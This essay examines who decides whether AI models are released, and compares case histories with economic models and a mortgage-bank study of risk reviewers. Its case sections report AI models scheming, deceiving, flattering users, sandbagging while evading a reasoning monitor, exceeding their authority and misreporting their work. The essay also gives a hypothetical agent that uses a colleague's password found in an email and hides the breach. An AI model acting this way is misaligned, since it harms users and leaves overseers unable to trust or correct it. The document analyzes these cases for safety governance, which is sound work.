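The evidence about Meta comes from one side of a lawsuit. In January 2026, Reuters reported on documents that New Mexico had filed in court. In them, Meta's safety staff warned that AI companions, which are chatbots with invented personalities, could have sexual conversations with minors. The state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved access for minors anyway. Meta says the state has selected its evidence misleadingly.

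### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account of a warning that a developer set aside. It explains how an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. Engineers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened another signal that had kept the flattery in check.

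Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI also had experts talk with each new model and judge its behavior. None of them identified sycophancy as the problem, but some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their unease. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

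The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch the update and does not name a person or committee. The Safety Advisory Group had little formal reason to take part, because the Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, and nobody expected a change in ChatGPT's personality to cause it.

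The trial could not have resolved the testers' concern. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well when users choose between two versions. OpenAI treated the trial as strong evidence that the update was good and the testers' impressions as weak evidence that it was bad, even though the two measured different things. A similar mistake helped JPMorgan's risk model pass its review, since the traders had no reason to question a number that suited them.

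OpenAI responded by promising to treat deception, unreliability and similar behavioral faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. It did not specify who could block a launch.

### An open model that OpenAI delayed

In July 2025, less than three months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI delayed releasing a model to do more safety tests. The model was to be its first in years with published weights, so anyone would be able to download it. AI News reported that OpenAI had expected to release it the following week and had postponed it before. Altman announced the delay without giving an end date, and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

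OpenAI released the model on August 5 under the name gpt-oss. According to the accompanying model card, OpenAI staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. That review is public, but there is no public account of what part, if any, the group or the board committee played in the delay. The delay could be one of the two that Kolter testified the committee had formally requested, but no public evidence connects them.

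The delay lasted about three weeks, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI and others were releasing strong open models. OpenAI could not have fixed a mistake in this release by restoring the previous version, as it did with GPT-4o.

### Advice and caution at Anthropic

In 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks. Anthropic attributed much of the behavior to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions. It trained the model further to fix this and released it on May 22, 2025, reporting that the fix had also largely removed the behavior Apollo described.

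Apollo had no veto and did not need one. It objected while engineers were still training the model, so Anthropic gave up little by following its advice. Anthropic also decided whether the repair had worked. If Apollo had held a delaying veto, it would have had to test the repaired model and agree that the repair had worked.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Her remark shows that Anthropic chose caution, but it is not evidence that the Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone else had refused to approve a less restricted version.

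Anthropic's position on pausing also shifted over the following months. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported temporary changes of pace and stricter security, including cutting most outbound internet traffic from the company's computing clusters. By the end of November, Amodei had paused the general release of new advanced models. None of these public statements mentions a dispute inside the company.

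### The pause and staged release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 6, 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra's cyber capability might be Critical. The next day, it announced the finding and the partial pause, and expanded its tests of the safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, so the finding had consequences without anyone having to persuade others to pause. A developer can write such a rule without giving anyone a veto, though someone still has to make the finding that triggers it.

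OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. On August 28 it restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements. When it described these steps on September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

By then the company had no doubt about Astra's abilities. In one expert assessment, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. The question for the release was whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI published two main pieces of evidence that they were:

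- Testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters to catch some of the remaining 8.5%.
- In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, staff gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left nearby systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

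OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from the monitor. The monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming on purpose.

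The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also examined Astra before release. Astra followed instructions to control the content of its own reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found that such abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so. It had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, and it took no position on how well they work overall.

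OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with some tests unfinished, and disclosed this the same day. It argued that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor and that monitors would check everything Astra did with tools. On September 9 it added a caution to the system card that the lack of failures in its behavior tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. No public information shows whether anyone inside the company had wanted to wait. A bank validator would probably have recorded the unfinished tests as a gap and asked for more time.

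OpenAI released the model in stages. Organizations in its Daybreak Access program got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use the most advanced cyber features. The release came 27 days after the announcement of the possible Critical rating.

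OpenAI has not said publicly who decided to slow Astra down or who decided to release it. On August 18, Altman announced a pause in some training and explained it on the company's behalf. Since the Preparedness Framework gives such decisions to leadership, he or someone he designated probably made them. The board committee could have intervened, and may have asked for the delay or approved the release, but OpenAI did not mention it.

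Employees may have influenced the decision without any formal power. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, the threat of resignations helped bring about the pause, as a veto could have, although a company can ignore that threat once it has replaced the people who might leave.

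### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. It had designed the model to do harder tasks with less human help. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

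In internal tests, the model OpenAI shelved was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of how it reported its own work (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

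The model had improved in another respect by becoming less "lazy," meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between the two, as quoted in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026). Suppose a user asks the model to update a spreadsheet that turns out to be locked. A lazy model stops, but a persistent one looks for a way in and may use a colleague's password that it finds in an email. If it then reports only that it has updated the spreadsheet, the user has no reason to look for a breach.

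Jain explained the decision to reporters, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether she, the advisory group, Altman or the board committee made it. She said the model did not meet OpenAI's standards for scope, authorization and communication with users. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, not honesty, so the advisory group's formal process was not the obvious place for this objection to start. The board committee can stop a release even when the thresholds permit it, but there is no public sign that it did so.

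The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update seventeen months earlier, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. This time the testers also had comparative results from two evaluations, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off. Jain published no passing score, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model.

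OpenAI also had less to lose from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers would miss an improvement but still have a leading model. But the news came out just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to announce a failure. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card seven weeks later, on November 17.

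Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. She did not say whether employees could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model, which played a key role in the Hugging Face breach.

### What these cases can show

| Model | What counted against release | Who decided | Outcome |
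|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing | No prior review by the joint safety board | Microsoft ran the test; individuals not public | Tested in India |
| Bard | Reviewers found it was not ready | Senior leaders, by Gennai's account | Limited launch |
| GPT-4o update | Some testers felt it was off | Not public | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Apollo advised against deployment | Not public | Trained further, then released |
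| gpt-oss | Safety tests were unfinished | Not public; Altman announced the delay | Released about three weeks late |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | Not public | Slowed, then released in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Not public | Cancelled |

OpenAI delayed or cancelled three of these releases without any known use of a formal veto. Advice or a bad test result can therefore precede a decision to stop, but it is harder to say whether either caused the decision. Altman had his own reasons to be careful in the summer of 2026, because the Hugging Face breach was recent and a public offering was ahead. If he already wanted to wait, the outcome would look the same as if the reviewers had persuaded him.

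The warnings that companies set aside rested mostly on judgment. Google's reviewers thought Bard was not ready, and OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o. The findings against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests that compared the models with a threshold or a predecessor. Executives may find it harder to overrule a measurement. But the two warnings they set aside also came earlier, so developers may have become more cautious as their models became more dangerous. Competition also differed, because Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, while OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it cancelled its successor.

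Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." The record supports his view that these decisions are ad hoc. Even the Astra slowdown, which followed from a written rule, ended when OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient. Kate Devlin of King's College London said of GPT-6.1 Astra that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe.

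The known cases are also a skewed sample. When a reviewer objects to a filter and engineers repair it before launch, people outside the company rarely hear about it. Suppose reviewers at several developers object to 40 releases, engineers fix the problem in 35, and executives override the reviewers in the other 5. If the public learns of three overrides and one repair, executives appear to override reviewers 75% of the time, when the true figure is 12.5%.

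The bias can also run the other way, because companies like to announce their own caution. OpenAI gave the news of the Astra slowdown to Axios first, whereas the public learned about the test in India from a former employee and about Bard from leaks. An override that does no visible harm, at a company whose staff don't talk to outsiders, will never appear in a table like this one. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing how many releases their reviewers examined each year, how many they objected to, and how many of those went ahead unchanged.

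## What the right to block changes: a simple model and evidence from lending

A veto changes the outcome only if the decision-maker would have ignored the same warning given as advice. The public record of releases rarely shows whether this was the case, but a worked example with invented numbers makes it easier to see when a veto would matter.

### When an executive ignores a warning

Suppose AI developers prepare 1,000 models for release, of which 100 (10%) would cause serious harm. Reviewers flag 80 of the harmful models and mistakenly flag 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model then has an 80 in 170 chance of being harmful, or about 47%, compared with 20 in 830, or about 2.4%, for an unflagged model.

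Each release earns the company 10, and each harmful one does 200 of harm to society. The executive who decides on releases values the company's gain in full but bears only part of the harm, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or his own conscience. If his part is 40, his expected loss from releasing a flagged model is 18.8 (47% of 40), which is more than the 10 gained, so he follows the reviewer's advice. If his part is 15, his expected loss is only 7.1, and he overrides the reviewer. He follows the advice when his part is above 21.25, which is 10 divided by 80/170.

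A veto over flagged releases stops the executive who bears 15, but makes no difference to the one who bears 40, who would hold those releases back anyway. Where the veto does change the decision, the company forgoes an average of 1.7 per candidate (17% of 10) and society avoids 16 of harm (8% of 200).

The veto helps when the harm to society from a harmful release is above 21.25 and the executive bears less than 21.25 of it. If the harm to society were only 20, the benefits lost by blocking the flagged models would exceed the harm prevented, and an executive would be right to override the reviewer.

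If each release were worth another 90 to the public, the veto would block 17 in benefits per candidate to prevent 16 in harm, and society would be slightly better off without it. A veto is therefore easier to defend for catastrophic risks than for ordinary faults.

A government could get the same result without a veto by making the executive bear more of the harm. In this example, raising his share from 15 to 22 would be enough. But fines and lawsuits work poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

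### A reviewer who is afraid to block

The example assumes that the reviewer flags the same models with or without a veto. But a false alarm from an adviser wastes only a few hours of an executive's time, while a reviewer who blocks a safe model may stop a launch, and colleagues will remember who blocked it. Suppose the fear of doing this leads the reviewer to flag only 50 of the 100 harmful models, but still flag 90 of the safe ones.

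| What happens to flagged models | Released, per 1,000 | Harmful among them | Net value per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive overrides every flag | 1,000 | 100 | −10 |
| Frank reviewer, every flag stops a release | 830 | 20 | +4.3 |
| Fearful reviewer, every flag stops a release | 860 | 50 | −1.4 |

Net value is the company's gain minus the harm to society. With a fearful reviewer, the veto gives up 1.4 of gain and avoids 10 of harm. Its net value is still much higher than when an executive ignores every warning, but it is lower than when a reviewer gives frank advice to an executive who listens, and slightly lower than when the company releases nothing.

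Even a fearful reviewer's veto improves the result by 8.6 if the chief executive would have overridden frank advice, but it makes the result worse by 5.7 if he would have followed that advice. A board that does not know which kind it will have should grant the veto if it sees more than about a 40% chance that he would override the advice. It would do better still to protect the reviewer's job and pay, so that the reviewer has less to fear.

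Fear may also make the reviewer clear more of the safe models. If the reviewer flags 50 harmful models and only 18 safe ones, a flagged model has a 74% chance of being harmful, and even the executive who bears 15 will follow the flag. Reviewers who rarely object are more persuasive when they do, but in this case the other 50 harmful models are released without objection.

### What a reviewer can credibly say

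An executive who knows that the reviewer is more cautious than he is will discount what the reviewer tells him. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information survives this. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. The two want somewhat different actions. They proved that in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither can gain by changing behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the sender can convey. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but corrected them and confirmed the theorem.)

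Suppose a model needs between 0 and 10 more weeks of work, with every length equally likely. The chief executive wants to delay for exactly as long as necessary, and the reviewer always wants one week more than that. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual delay and the delay they want. If the executive believed whatever number the reviewer reported, the reviewer would add a week. The executive would learn to subtract it, the reviewer would add two, and soon the reported numbers would be uninformative.

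The reviewer can still credibly say only "short" or "long." If the model needs less than 3 weeks, the reviewer says "short," and the executive delays by 1.5 weeks, the middle of that range. Otherwise the reviewer says "long," and the executive delays by 6.5 weeks. When the model needs exactly 3 weeks, the reviewer would like a delay of 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the reviewer has no reason to lie. But the executive delays a model that needs 4 weeks by the same amount as one that needs 9.

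The executive might do better to let the reviewer choose the delay. He would then wait one week too long every time, whereas with advice his typical error is about 1.8 weeks. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a boss should hand the decision to a better-informed subordinate unless their interests differ a great deal. In the example, once the reviewer wants more than about 2.9 extra weeks, the executive does better to ignore the reviewer and always delay by five weeks.

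Dessein also found that when a boss delegates a decision, keeping a veto over the subordinate's choice usually makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The veto here belongs to the boss, and in an AI company it would be the executive's power to override the reviewer. A subordinate who fears rejection proposes what the boss is likely to accept, so the decision uses less of what the subordinate knows. Under Dessein's assumptions, an executive whose interests are close to the reviewer's should let the reviewer decide and give up the override.

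These assumptions fit a choice of how long to delay better than a choice of whether to release. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies decisions with only two options and reaches a different result. If the boss has no information of her own and the expert's bias is small, advice leads to the same decisions as letting the expert decide. If the bias is so large that the boss stops listening, she does better to decide herself. The paper's expert is biased toward acceptance, while a safety reviewer usually leans toward rejection, but the same reasoning applies.

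To see why, suppose the reviewer can sort the 170 flagged models into 70 severe cases, of which 56 (80%) are harmful, and 100 moderate cases, of which 24 (24%) are harmful. The reviewer cares about the full 200 and wants to stop both kinds.

The executive who bears 40 would release a moderate case if he could recognize one, because his average loss would be only 9.6. But the reviewer says only "don't release" for every flagged case, and flagged cases are bad enough on average that he obeys. The reviewer therefore gets every decision they want, even without the right to block a release.

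The executive who bears 15 would stop only the severe cases. The reviewer could try to get those stopped by calling them severe, but would then be tempted to call the moderate ones severe too. The executive expects this, so treats "severe" as an ordinary flag and releases all 170.

Evidence that the executive can check himself would help. If the reviewer could prove which cases were severe, the executive would stop those 70, and society would avoid 11.2 of harm per candidate, compared with 16 under a veto. This may be one reason executives seem to set aside testers' impressions more readily than measurements.

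Garfagnini and colleagues also consider the case where both sides have evidence. The unbiased side does better when it hears the other's recommendation and then decides alone than when both must agree to accept. If both must agree, the side that is keen to accept can vote yes more freely, knowing that the other may still refuse. By this reasoning, Anthropic's chief executive might approve a release too readily because the Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve it. In the model, however, the two sides vote without talking to each other first, whereas two executives would normally discuss the decision.

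Advice can even be better than delegation when the expert chooses what to investigate. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert with the power to decide learns only what he needs for his own purposes. An adviser whose boss discounts one-sided advice may, in some circumstances, look for information equally useful to himself and his boss. A safety reviewer with a veto could concentrate on finding dangers, whereas one who has to persuade the chief executive would also need to find out whether a narrower release would keep most customers.

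All these models are about what is best for the boss, who suffers from his own bad decisions. They can explain why a chief executive might choose to give a reviewer more power, but they don't show what is best for people outside the company, who bear at least 160 of the 200 in the example and have no part in the decision.

### Formal and real authority

An executive with the right to decide may still have little influence on what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each work to learn which of several projects is best. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favorite and the boss approves it, because his choice is on average better for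 her than doing nothing or guessing.

The boss is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The subordinate determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a reviewer understands a model's risks 80% of the time and the chief executive does so half the time, the reviewer has real authority in 40% of cases. If the chief executive is so busy that he understands the risks only 10% of the time, the share rises to 72%.

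Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. At an AI developer, however, the safety reviewer and the head of product are both subordinates, and the head of product recommends release and has usually announced a date. A chief executive with only an hour to decide may approve the head of product's proposal as readily as the reviewer's. Urgency helps the reviewer only if the company prohibits releasing a model until someone has approved its safeguards.

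Formal authority also affects how hard people work. A reviewer who can only advise gains nothing from investigating if the executive is already informed and prefers something else. In the model, an adviser's reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that the executive is informed. For a reviewer with the right to decide, it is proportional to 1 − *βE*, where *β* measures how much the reviewer gets of what they want when the executive chooses. If *E* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6, these values are 0.5 and 0.7, so the right to decide makes the reviewer's effort 40% more rewarding, provided the executive's own effort stays the same.

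This is an argument for a veto, but the reviewer's fear of using one works against it. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves that fear out, because the subordinate earns a fixed wage and nobody punishes him for his choice. Their result therefore suggests that a company granting a veto should also protect the reviewer from punishment for using it, or it may lose the reviewer's extra effort.

The right to decide can also make people more willing to share information. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's withholds information, because a well-informed boss would overrule him more often. A subordinate who cannot be overruled can share it without that risk. Similarly, a safety reviewer with only an advisory role might not mention a restricted release that would satisfy the chief executive but not the reviewer. With a veto, the reviewer could discuss that option freely.

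### How a veto changes what people propose

The analysis so far takes the candidates for release as given. In practice, product teams decide which models to submit and how much to repair them first, and they may decide differently if they expect a refusal.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, studies a boss who knows less than a subordinate but can veto the subordinate's proposals. Unlike Dessein, Marino finds that keeping the veto is better than delegating at any feasible difference in interests, if the veto leads the subordinate to drop bad projects he would otherwise have carried out and such projects are common enough. The two results rest on different assumptions about what the parties want and which projects are likely. Marino's boss is the better match for a reviewer who knows less about an AI model than the engineers who built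 it.

Suppose the head of product knows that a model is harmful and could make it safe at a cost of 4, but bears none of the harm himself. If the executive overrides every flag, an unrepaired model earns 10 and a repaired one earns 6, so the head of product does not repair it. If every flag stops a release, an unrepaired model has only a 20% chance of being released, for an expected value of 2. A repaired model has a 90% chance, for an expected value of 9, or 5 after the cost of the repair, so he repairs it.

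If every head of product did this, the reviewer would flag 100 of the 1,000 models and all 100 would be safe. Someone who counted only the blocked releases would conclude that the reviewer did nothing but harm.

An executive who usually follows advice could produce only some of the same repairs. As more teams repair their models, a flagged model becomes less likely to be harmful. Once fewer than 4% of submitted models are harmful, that chance drops below 25%, and the executive who bears 40 starts to override flags. Teams then have less reason to make repairs. A reviewer who cares about the full 200 would keep blocking flagged models until fewer than about 0.7% of submissions were harmful. A veto can therefore be useful even to an executive who agrees with the reviewer today, because it assures product teams that he won't start overriding flags later.

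The person who needs approval may also compromise in advance. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) models a proposer who needs the consent of someone whose preferences he does not know exactly. Under reasonable conditions, his best strategy is to let that person choose any option between no change and the one the proposer wants most. A chief executive might similarly let the reviewer choose between releasing a model to vetted laboratories, to paying customers or to everyone. The reviewer would often get their preferred option without blocking anything.

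According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022), a veto can also make the proposer more honest. Suppose the head of product values a full release at 2, a restricted one at 1 and none at 0, however safe the model is. If the reviewer approves every restricted release but refuses half of the full ones at random, either request is worth 1 on average to the head of product, who then gains nothing by exaggerating the model's safety. No company would tolerate random refusals for long, but tougher tests for more ambitious releases would reduce the temptation to exaggerate in a similar way.

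### What happened at a mortgage bank

The best evidence on a reviewer's power comes from lending. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank and found that requiring approval from risk management reduced defaults by more than 50%.

The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. A loan officer entered each application into a computer system, which rated the applicant from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the loan with the value of the home. The officer could approve good applications alone. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who read the documents, questioned the officer by email or telephone, and made the final decision, usually within a day or two. The system rejected the worst applications automatically.

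Risk managers could use their judgment to approve or reject loans. They turned down a couple in their mid-forties who had no savings and two expensive car loans, and who had not budgeted for repairs to the old house they wanted. They approved a 33-year-old IT specialist whose payments would take 60% of her income, because she had saved €100,000 and could easily find another job.

According to an earlier version of the study, from January 2014, the bank received 76,372 applications between February 2008 and September 2011 that the system did not reject, and 8,512 of them needed a risk manager's approval. Risk managers approved about 80% of those 8,512. Berg counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower was 90 days behind or seemed unlikely to pay.

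In May 2009 the bank began to require approval for more loans. Among loans worth more than 90% and up to 100% of the home's value, applicants rated 6 now needed approval and applicants rated 5 still did not. The default rates of the two groups changed as follows:

| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (approval never needed) | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 (approval needed from May 2009) | 14.15% | 2.54% |

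Defaults fell in both groups as the economy improved, but much further in the group that now needed approval. Although that group had the worse rating, its borrowers now defaulted less often than those in the other group. Using all the loans and allowing for differences between borrowers, Berg estimated that the new rule cut the odds of default by about 60%.

He also compared applicants just on either side of the new line, who should otherwise be similar. Approval lowered the default rate there by about 3 percentage points. Before May 2009, when the line did not exist, the default rate showed no such drop between ratings 5 and 6.

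Loan officers could have distorted this comparison by changing an applicant's details to avoid a review. Berg therefore reran the comparison with the figures they first entered. The estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 points, although it became less certain statistically.

Berg attributes the result to the risk managers' different incentives. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so it probably did not come from risk managers knowing more. In a talk about the study, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against making someone a saint. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but the devil's advocate's presence was enough to keep the candidate's supporters careful. If risk managers work the same way, part of the fall in defaults came from applications that loan officers improved or never sent.

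Rejections could also explain much of the fall in defaults. Berg roughly estimated that if requiring risk managers' approval halved a default rate of 5%, the loans they rejected would have defaulted at a rate of 15%. But his formula, which assumes that they rejected a third of the loans, gives 10%. The 80% approval rate suggests that they rejected a fifth, which would give 15%. At either rate, the bank would probably have lost money on those loans, because it earned a margin of only about 1% a year.

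### How much the mortgage study says about vetoes

Berg compared loans that needed a risk manager's approval with loans that no risk manager saw, so his results do not show how a veto differs from advice. In the worked example, a veto reduces the share of harmful models among those released from 10% to 2.4%, but advice has the same effect if the executive follows it. To compare the two, the bank would have had to give risk managers only an advisory role on some of the loans.

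The loan officers' pay suggests that advice alone would have done less. An officer who earned more by lending more and did not take the blame for defaults resembles the executive who bears 15. But a branch manager who took some of the blame might have followed a risk manager's advice without being forced to.

The study also covers only one bank. DeYoung (2014), who discussed it at a conference, noted that the bank introduced the rule during a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high, and asked whether the rule would be worthwhile in an expansion. He also asked how it affected the bank's earnings, growth and staff turnover. A bank could eliminate defaults by lending to nobody, so fewer defaults do not prove the rule was good. Berg's rough estimate of the losses on rejected loans partly addresses this concern.

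Other research on controls is less encouraging. Berg cites work by Brown and colleagues, who found that loan officers responded to internal risk controls by inflating their subjective assessments of borrowers, and experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people made less effort when they felt controlled. An AI developer's engineers could react to a veto in the same ways, for example by training a model to do well on the reviewer's tests without making it safer.

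### Why releases are harder to study than loans

A bank makes thousands of similar loans and learns within two years which ones defaulted. To detect a fall in the default rate from 5% to 2.5% by the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 900 loans with a reviewer and 900 without. A developer that released ten major models a year would need 180 years to release that many. If the harm occurred in one release in 1,000, the researcher would need about 47,000 releases in each group to detect that a reviewer had halved that rate.

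A veto is also harder to use well when the reviewer makes few decisions. The mortgage bank's risk managers had informally committed to approving a certain share of applications, which kept them from rejecting too many. An AI reviewer who sees four major models a year cannot sensibly aim to approve 80% of them. The mortgage applications that needed approval averaged €139,000, and each refused model matters far more to the company than one lost mortgage of that size, so the AI reviewer will come under more pressure.

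Loans and releases also differ in who bears the losses from a mistake. The mortgage bank kept its loans instead of selling them to investors, so it suffered the losses itself and had good reason to give risk managers the final say. In the worked example, the executive who bears 15 would be worse off granting a veto, because the company would lose 1.7 per candidate and he would be spared only 1.2. The executive who bears 40 gains from a veto only if it makes product teams more careful. The companies that most need a veto over their leader are therefore the least likely to create one voluntarily, and directors, governments or the public will usually have to demand it.

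Developers could still collect better evidence. Before seeing the reviewer's finding, the executive could write down whether he intended to release the model and under what conditions. If he often changed his mind afterwards, the advice had influence. If he never did, the company would learn, before a disaster, that its reviewers were stopping nothing.

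## Rules that limit a leadership override

A company that won't give its safety reviewer a veto can make the reviewer's advice harder to override. It can require the chief executive to explain a rejection in writing, report it to the board, let the reviewer publish a dissent, or get the consent of a higher body. It can also take away the chief executive's power to choose and dismiss the reviewer. California, New York and the European Union have added legal duties, but none of them requires a reviewer who can block a release.

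These rules are easiest to compare using the earlier example, in which testers got past a model's filter in 9 of 60 attempts. The reviewer recommends releasing the model only to vetted laboratories, but the chief executive wants to release it to everyone on Monday.

### A written answer to the reviewer

Under the mildest rule, the chief executive may go ahead with Monday's release but must first write down why he rejects the recommendation. If he writes that few people will attack the filter, colleagues can challenge this before the release, and the company can check it afterwards. If monitors find 300 accounts attacking the filter in the first week, he was wrong, and the company should give the same argument less weight next time.

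In Rosenbacke and colleagues' version, the record would also show who supplied the evidence and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary that names the person who decided. Three of the authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the proposal.

An executive can satisfy such a rule with a vague paragraph from the company's lawyers. The company can make that harder by requiring the executive to state what evidence would prove the decision wrong. For example, the executive might have to commit to restricting the model if more than 20 attackers get past the filter in a month. Besides the release decision, Rosenbacke and colleagues would record earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

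A chief executive who decides alone and gives his reasons in writing cannot later say that the reviewer cleared the release. A veto could make it less clear who is accountable, but that does not rule it out, because a company that requires two approvals can record both and hold both people responsible. Schuett and colleagues warn of a more practical problem, that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Engineers might test a filter less carefully if they expect the reviewer to catch whatever they miss.

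Personal accountability can also go too far. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare excessive accountability to judging surgeons by their death rates, which they can keep low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a release decision by whether the person who made it disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning, even if the release later went badly.

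### Notice to the board and a published dissent

Another rule is that someone other than the chief executive must always send the board the safety reviewer's recommendation and the chief executive's answer before the release. Otherwise, even a board committee that can halt a release, like OpenAI's, may learn of the problem too late.

Whether automatic notice is triggered depends on what counts as rejecting a recommendation. The chief executive could accept the recommendation "in part," add a warning label to the model, release it to everyone and report no disagreement. The reviewer should therefore decide whether the company has followed the advice. Even then, the chief executive may press the reviewer to soften the recommendation until there is nothing to report, much as a bank's statisticians may press a validator to grade a finding as medium instead of high.

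A published dissent reaches customers, employees and investors as well as directors. But attackers could learn from a full account of the dispute that the filter fails 15% of the time, and perhaps how to beat it. The company could disclose that there was a disagreement and keep the evidence confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also withhold the names of those who objected, so that junior employees can say no without being punished.

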